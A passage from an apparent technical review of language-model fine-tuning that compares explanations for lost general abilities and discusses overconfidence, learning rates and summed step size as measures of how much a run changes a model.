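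| Feature drift controlled by the learning rate | No prediction | No prediction | Falls as features rotate, less at low rates | Fits the extra damage at constant or high rates, but not the recovery that Ren and colleagues saw |
| Distance times curvature | No prediction | No prediction | Falls as the weights move further, faster from a sharp start | Fits the fall in IFEval on some customer tasks, but not the same recovery |

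No row covers all three measures. The recovery is the hardest result to explain with either of the last two explanations, because the weights had presumably moved further from the pretrained model by the time instruction-following passed its original level. Part of the recovery may have come from answers getting short enough to finish, which neither explanation covers. Both concern the loss of what the model learned in pretraining, but a reasoning model's score also depends on a new way of answering that it has only half learned after one epoch.

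### Do pretrained models resist overfitting?

They do if we measure the task score on examples like the training data. That score held up under long training for both BERT classifiers and customer tasks. A good starting point helps explain this, because the model can learn the task with a small change, without fitting a strange rule to each example.

The claim is false for the model's predicted probabilities, because a good starting point doesn't stop a model from becoming overconfident. On the same customer tasks, validation loss rose while the scores stayed steady.

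It can also be false for abilities outside the task. The fine-tuning loss has no term for these abilities, so they are protected only by the model staying close to its pretrained weights. That protection depends on the learning rate and the sharpness of the pretrained model. Gekhman and colleagues showed that new facts in the data weaken it further.

For the same reasons, the number of epochs can't measure how strongly a run is regularised. The linear theory uses the sum of the step sizes instead. With 5,000 examples and a batch size of 8, two epochs at a constant rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ give a sum of 0.0375. Eight epochs at a tenth of that rate give 0.015, so by this measure the longer run trains the model less than half as much.

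The sum isn't a complete measure either, since Rofin and colleagues found that the same step rotates a sharper model's features further. In O'Neill and colleagues' two eight-epoch runs on the support task, the model trained with a constant learning rate lost much more of its general instruction-following than the other.
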